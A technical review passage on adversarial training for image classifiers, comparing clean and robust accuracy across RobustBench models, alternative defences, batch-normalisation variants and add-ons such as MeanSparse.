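Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the comparisons used a similar architecture because no clean accuracy had been published for the exact one. For exact matches alone, the average losses were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points.

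Averages over many years overstate how much clean accuracy is now lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.8% clean accuracy. One adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.4%, only 2.4 points less, and 67.3% robust accuracy. The gap is larger on ImageNet, where the ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.5% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one in the table has 64.0%.

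Developers can recover some clean accuracy by combining an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, which does this without further training, has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading adversarially trained network. It gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy, but it has to run two networks.

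Adversarial training also protects less well against changes that were absent from training. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example in which an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example, since they report that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of damage. But it can fail almost completely against a deliberate attack of an unfamiliar type. The smooth, visually limited attack of Kassis and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.8%.

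Changes to the architecture can help adversarial training protect against more kinds of attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks against perturbations limited at each pixel, then tested them against attacks that limit the perturbation's overall size in other ways. Small architectural changes, especially replacing the step that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers, improved robustness to these unfamiliar attacks even more than to the one used in training.

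### The alternatives beside adversarial training

RobustBench cannot rank most of the defences that need less computation than adversarial training. Its rules exclude defences that act randomly, run an optimisation for each picture or generally give zero gradients, because such defences often hinder an attack without making the network much more robust. Any comparison therefore has to draw on separate studies.

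In the next table, "yes" means that a suitable white-box attack targeted the complete defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Upper bound" means that the attack was weaker than it could have been, which makes the alternative defence look more robust. Rows with neither label can't be compared with the adversarially trained networks at the top.

| Defence | Data and budget | Attack | Attacker | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Comparable? |
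|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | White-box | 93.7% | 73.7% | Yes |
| Adversarial training, single-step | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | White-box | 83.3% | 43.2% | Yes |
| Stored statistics refitted on attacked pictures | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | White-box | 93.7% | 0.4% | Yes |
| DiffPure, majority of ten purifications | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Exact gradients | White-box | – | 39.5% | Yes |
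| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adaptive, averaged over draws | White-box | 81.1% | 29.9% | Yes |
| ABNN | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 5 steps | White-box | 87.5% | 31.5% | Upper bound |
| PAP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adaptive PGD, 40 steps | White-box | – | 17.6% | Upper bound |
| Test-batch statistics | CIFAR-10, 5/255 | PGD | Uncertain | 87.2% | 46.6% | No: smaller budget, possibly a transfer attack |
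| RobustNorm | CIFAR-10, no fixed budget | Carlini–Wagner | Probably white-box | – | 29.2% | No: different limit |
| Stein layer | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | PGD, 5 short steps | White-box | About 80% | 32.1% | No: steps too short for the budget |
| DAD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD that makes detection easier | White-box | 94.2% | 67.5% | No: no attempt to evade the detector |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | Averaged over draws | White-box | – | 0.0% | No: different data |
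| Noise and fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, 13/255 | Square Attack, 10,000 queries | Black-box | 92.4% | 37.8% of attacks failed | No: black-box |

None of the alternatives with a comparable result or an upper bound matches even single-step adversarial training, a 2020 method designed for speed. DiffPure comes closest, with 39.5% accuracy under attack compared with 43.2% for single-step training. That difference may not be real, because Kassis and colleagues attacked only a few hundred pictures. DiffPure also has higher clean accuracy, at 92.4% in the tests reported in *ADBM*. But it takes far longer to classify a picture, and the best adversarially trained networks are more accurate than DiffPure on both clean and attacked pictures.

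Among the alternatives, only DAD has a figure above 50%, and that figure comes from an attack that was not designed to evade its detector. The alternatives compare better in the black-box row. Adversarial training made Square Attack fail 49.9% of the time in the same test, but its advantage was smaller than under white-box attacks, and it reduced clean accuracy by about three points more.

### One set of statistics for two kinds of picture

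Some developers train on clean and attacked pictures together, hoping to preserve clean accuracy. With batch normalisation this can go wrong, because one mean and one variance must serve both kinds of picture. Suppose that a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on clean pictures, and a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on attacked ones. For an equal mixture of the two,

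mean = (2.0 + 2.6)/2 = 2.3

variance = (1.0² + 1.2²)/2 + 0.3² = 1.31

After normalisation with these values, the clean images average −0.26 and the attacked images average +0.26. The next layer then has to apply the same weights to two differently centred signals.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille tested two ways to avoid this. The first gives the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for clean pictures and one for attacked ones, and shares all the other weights. The second replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each picture separately. They trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255 and attacked them with 2,000 steps of PGD.

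| Training pictures | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Batch | 78.9% | – |
| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | Batch, shared | – | 20.9% |
| Both | Batch, separate; clean set in use | 79.3% | – |
| Both | Batch, separate; attacked set in use | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Adding clean images to adversarial training nearly halved robust accuracy when clean and attacked images shared batch-normalisation statistics. Separate batch-normalisation layers for the two kinds of image restored it, but the operator has to choose which layers to use without knowing whether an image has been attacked. The layers for attacked images give only two points more clean accuracy than training on attacked images alone. Group normalisation avoids the choice and gives five points more.

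The separate layers also have their own scales and shifts, so that result alone doesn't show that the statistics were the cause. The group normalisation result is better evidence, because clean and attacked pictures shared every learned parameter there.

These robust accuracies look high for a budget of 16/255 because the attacker had to force one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. They can't be compared with AutoAttack results. The networks contain no randomness for the attack to average over, and its 2,000 steps were a thorough search. Ten steps would have missed the problem. In one configuration, a related training method that also mixed the two kinds of picture scored 47.0% under ten steps but 2.7% under 2,000.

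Sharing batch-normalisation statistics between clean and adversarial images may not be a problem at ordinary perturbation sizes. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training with shared statistics stayed robust to strong attacks at 8/255, and earlier work had found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Smaller perturbations presumably shift the statistics less, so one set can work for both kinds of image.

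Training with the stored statistics during the last ten epochs raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% without adding overhead, even when the training data contained no clean pictures.

### Training without the layer

NoFrost, which Haotao Wang and colleagues published in 2022, removes batch normalisation and trains on both clean and adversarial images, using a network designed to train stably without normalisation layers. On ImageNet, they reported 74.1% clean accuracy for a ResNet-50, compared with 59.3% for adversarial training with batch normalisation and 76.1% for ordinary training. Accuracy under PGD was 23.6%, compared with 13.6% for adversarial training with batch normalisation.

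The result agrees with Xie and Yuille's finding on group normalisation, and the gain in clean accuracy is much larger. However, a PGD result isn't enough to determine how NoFrost would rank on RobustBench. The baseline is also weak, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench has higher clean accuracy, at 64.0%. Removing batch normalisation here improves adversarial training but doesn't replace it. Ordinarily trained networks without batch normalisation lost almost all their accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 1/255.

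### Adversarial training of the normalisation layers alone

A developer with an ordinary network could adversarially train only its batch-normalisation layers. Walter and colleagues tried several versions of this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on 1,000 images.

| What adversarial training changes | Starting point | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
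| Stored statistics only | Ordinary network | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| Scales and shifts only | Ordinary network | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | Ordinary network | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, plus the first and last layers | Ordinary network | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | Random weights | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| Everything | Random weights | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Training 0.15% of the parameters gives about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. The same procedure achieves almost nothing with random features, so the ordinary network must already contain some features that resist attack. All these networks are deterministic, so AutoAttack is a suitable test.

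The savings in computation are smaller than one would expect from the number of parameters, because each update still requires ten steps of PGD, and each step runs forwards and backwards through the whole network. The main saving would come from needing fewer updates.

The approach may also fail on harder problems. Xie and Yuille retrained the batch-normalisation layers of an ordinary ImageNet network on attacked pictures and measured 0% accuracy under their PGD attack at 16/255. Retraining these layers in an adversarially trained network on clean pictures raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Adversarially trained filters therefore produce features that also work for clean pictures, but ordinary filters don't produce enough robust features.

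### New statistics after adversarial training

Changing the batch-normalisation statistics of a trained network helps most when the network was adversarially trained. With the noise-matched statistics of Nandy and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 62.4% accuracy under strong random noise, compared with 22.0% for one trained only on clean images.

That resistance to noise is useful for randomised smoothing, whose guarantees also hold against attacks that average over randomness. But it isn't evidence that new batch-normalisation statistics improve an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

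Using test-batch statistics raised the PGD accuracy of Awais and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 30.5% in relative terms, a smaller gain than for their ordinary network. Part of the 30.5% gain may only reflect adversarial examples that transferred poorly.

### Random normalisation

Two other methods add randomness to adversarial training. Random Normalization Aggregation (RNA), published in 2022, replaces each batch-normalisation layer with several kinds of normalisation and picks among them at random for every classification. An adversarial example built for one combination may fail against another. Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU), the 2025 method of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, randomly draws new means and standard deviations for a network's features.

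RobustBench's rules exclude RNA and FSU when they act randomly at test time. An AutoAttack score is also weak evidence of their robustness, since AutoAttack greatly overstated the robustness of Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations. A convincing test of either method would need a stronger attack that averages over random draws, and a comparison with the same adversarially trained network with the randomness turned off.

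### Add-ons that raised AutoAttack scores

MeanSparse is a deterministic add-on for networks that have already undergone adversarial training. It replaces activations close to their channel's mean with the mean itself, on the idea that these small variations matter little for classification but help an attacker. Within that range, a small change in the activation does not change MeanSparse's output, so the gradient there is zero, as it is for rounded pixel values.

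RobustBench lists the results of attacks that use BPDA to get past input preprocessing. The table also includes AutoAttack accuracies and the lowest known accuracies for ImageNet, from Bunzel and from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| Data and network | Adversarial training alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
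| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.6% | 62.1% | 58.9% |

MeanSparse raised every network's AutoAttack score by one to three points, but each network's lowest known accuracy under attack is lower with MeanSparse than without it. The apparent gain came from attacks that failed, and MeanSparse probably made the networks slightly less robust.

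Adversarial training can also produce misleading gradients. Many leading networks use TRADES, a version of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for clean and attacked images. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that TRADES masks gradients at some settings. Developers therefore need to run adaptive tests on both the adversarially trained network and any defence they add to it.

Add-ons that correct the image or the network at test time have a similar record. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested five of them on robust networks, and four lowered robust accuracy. Adding noise to the input is the clearest exception, but it helps only against query attacks.
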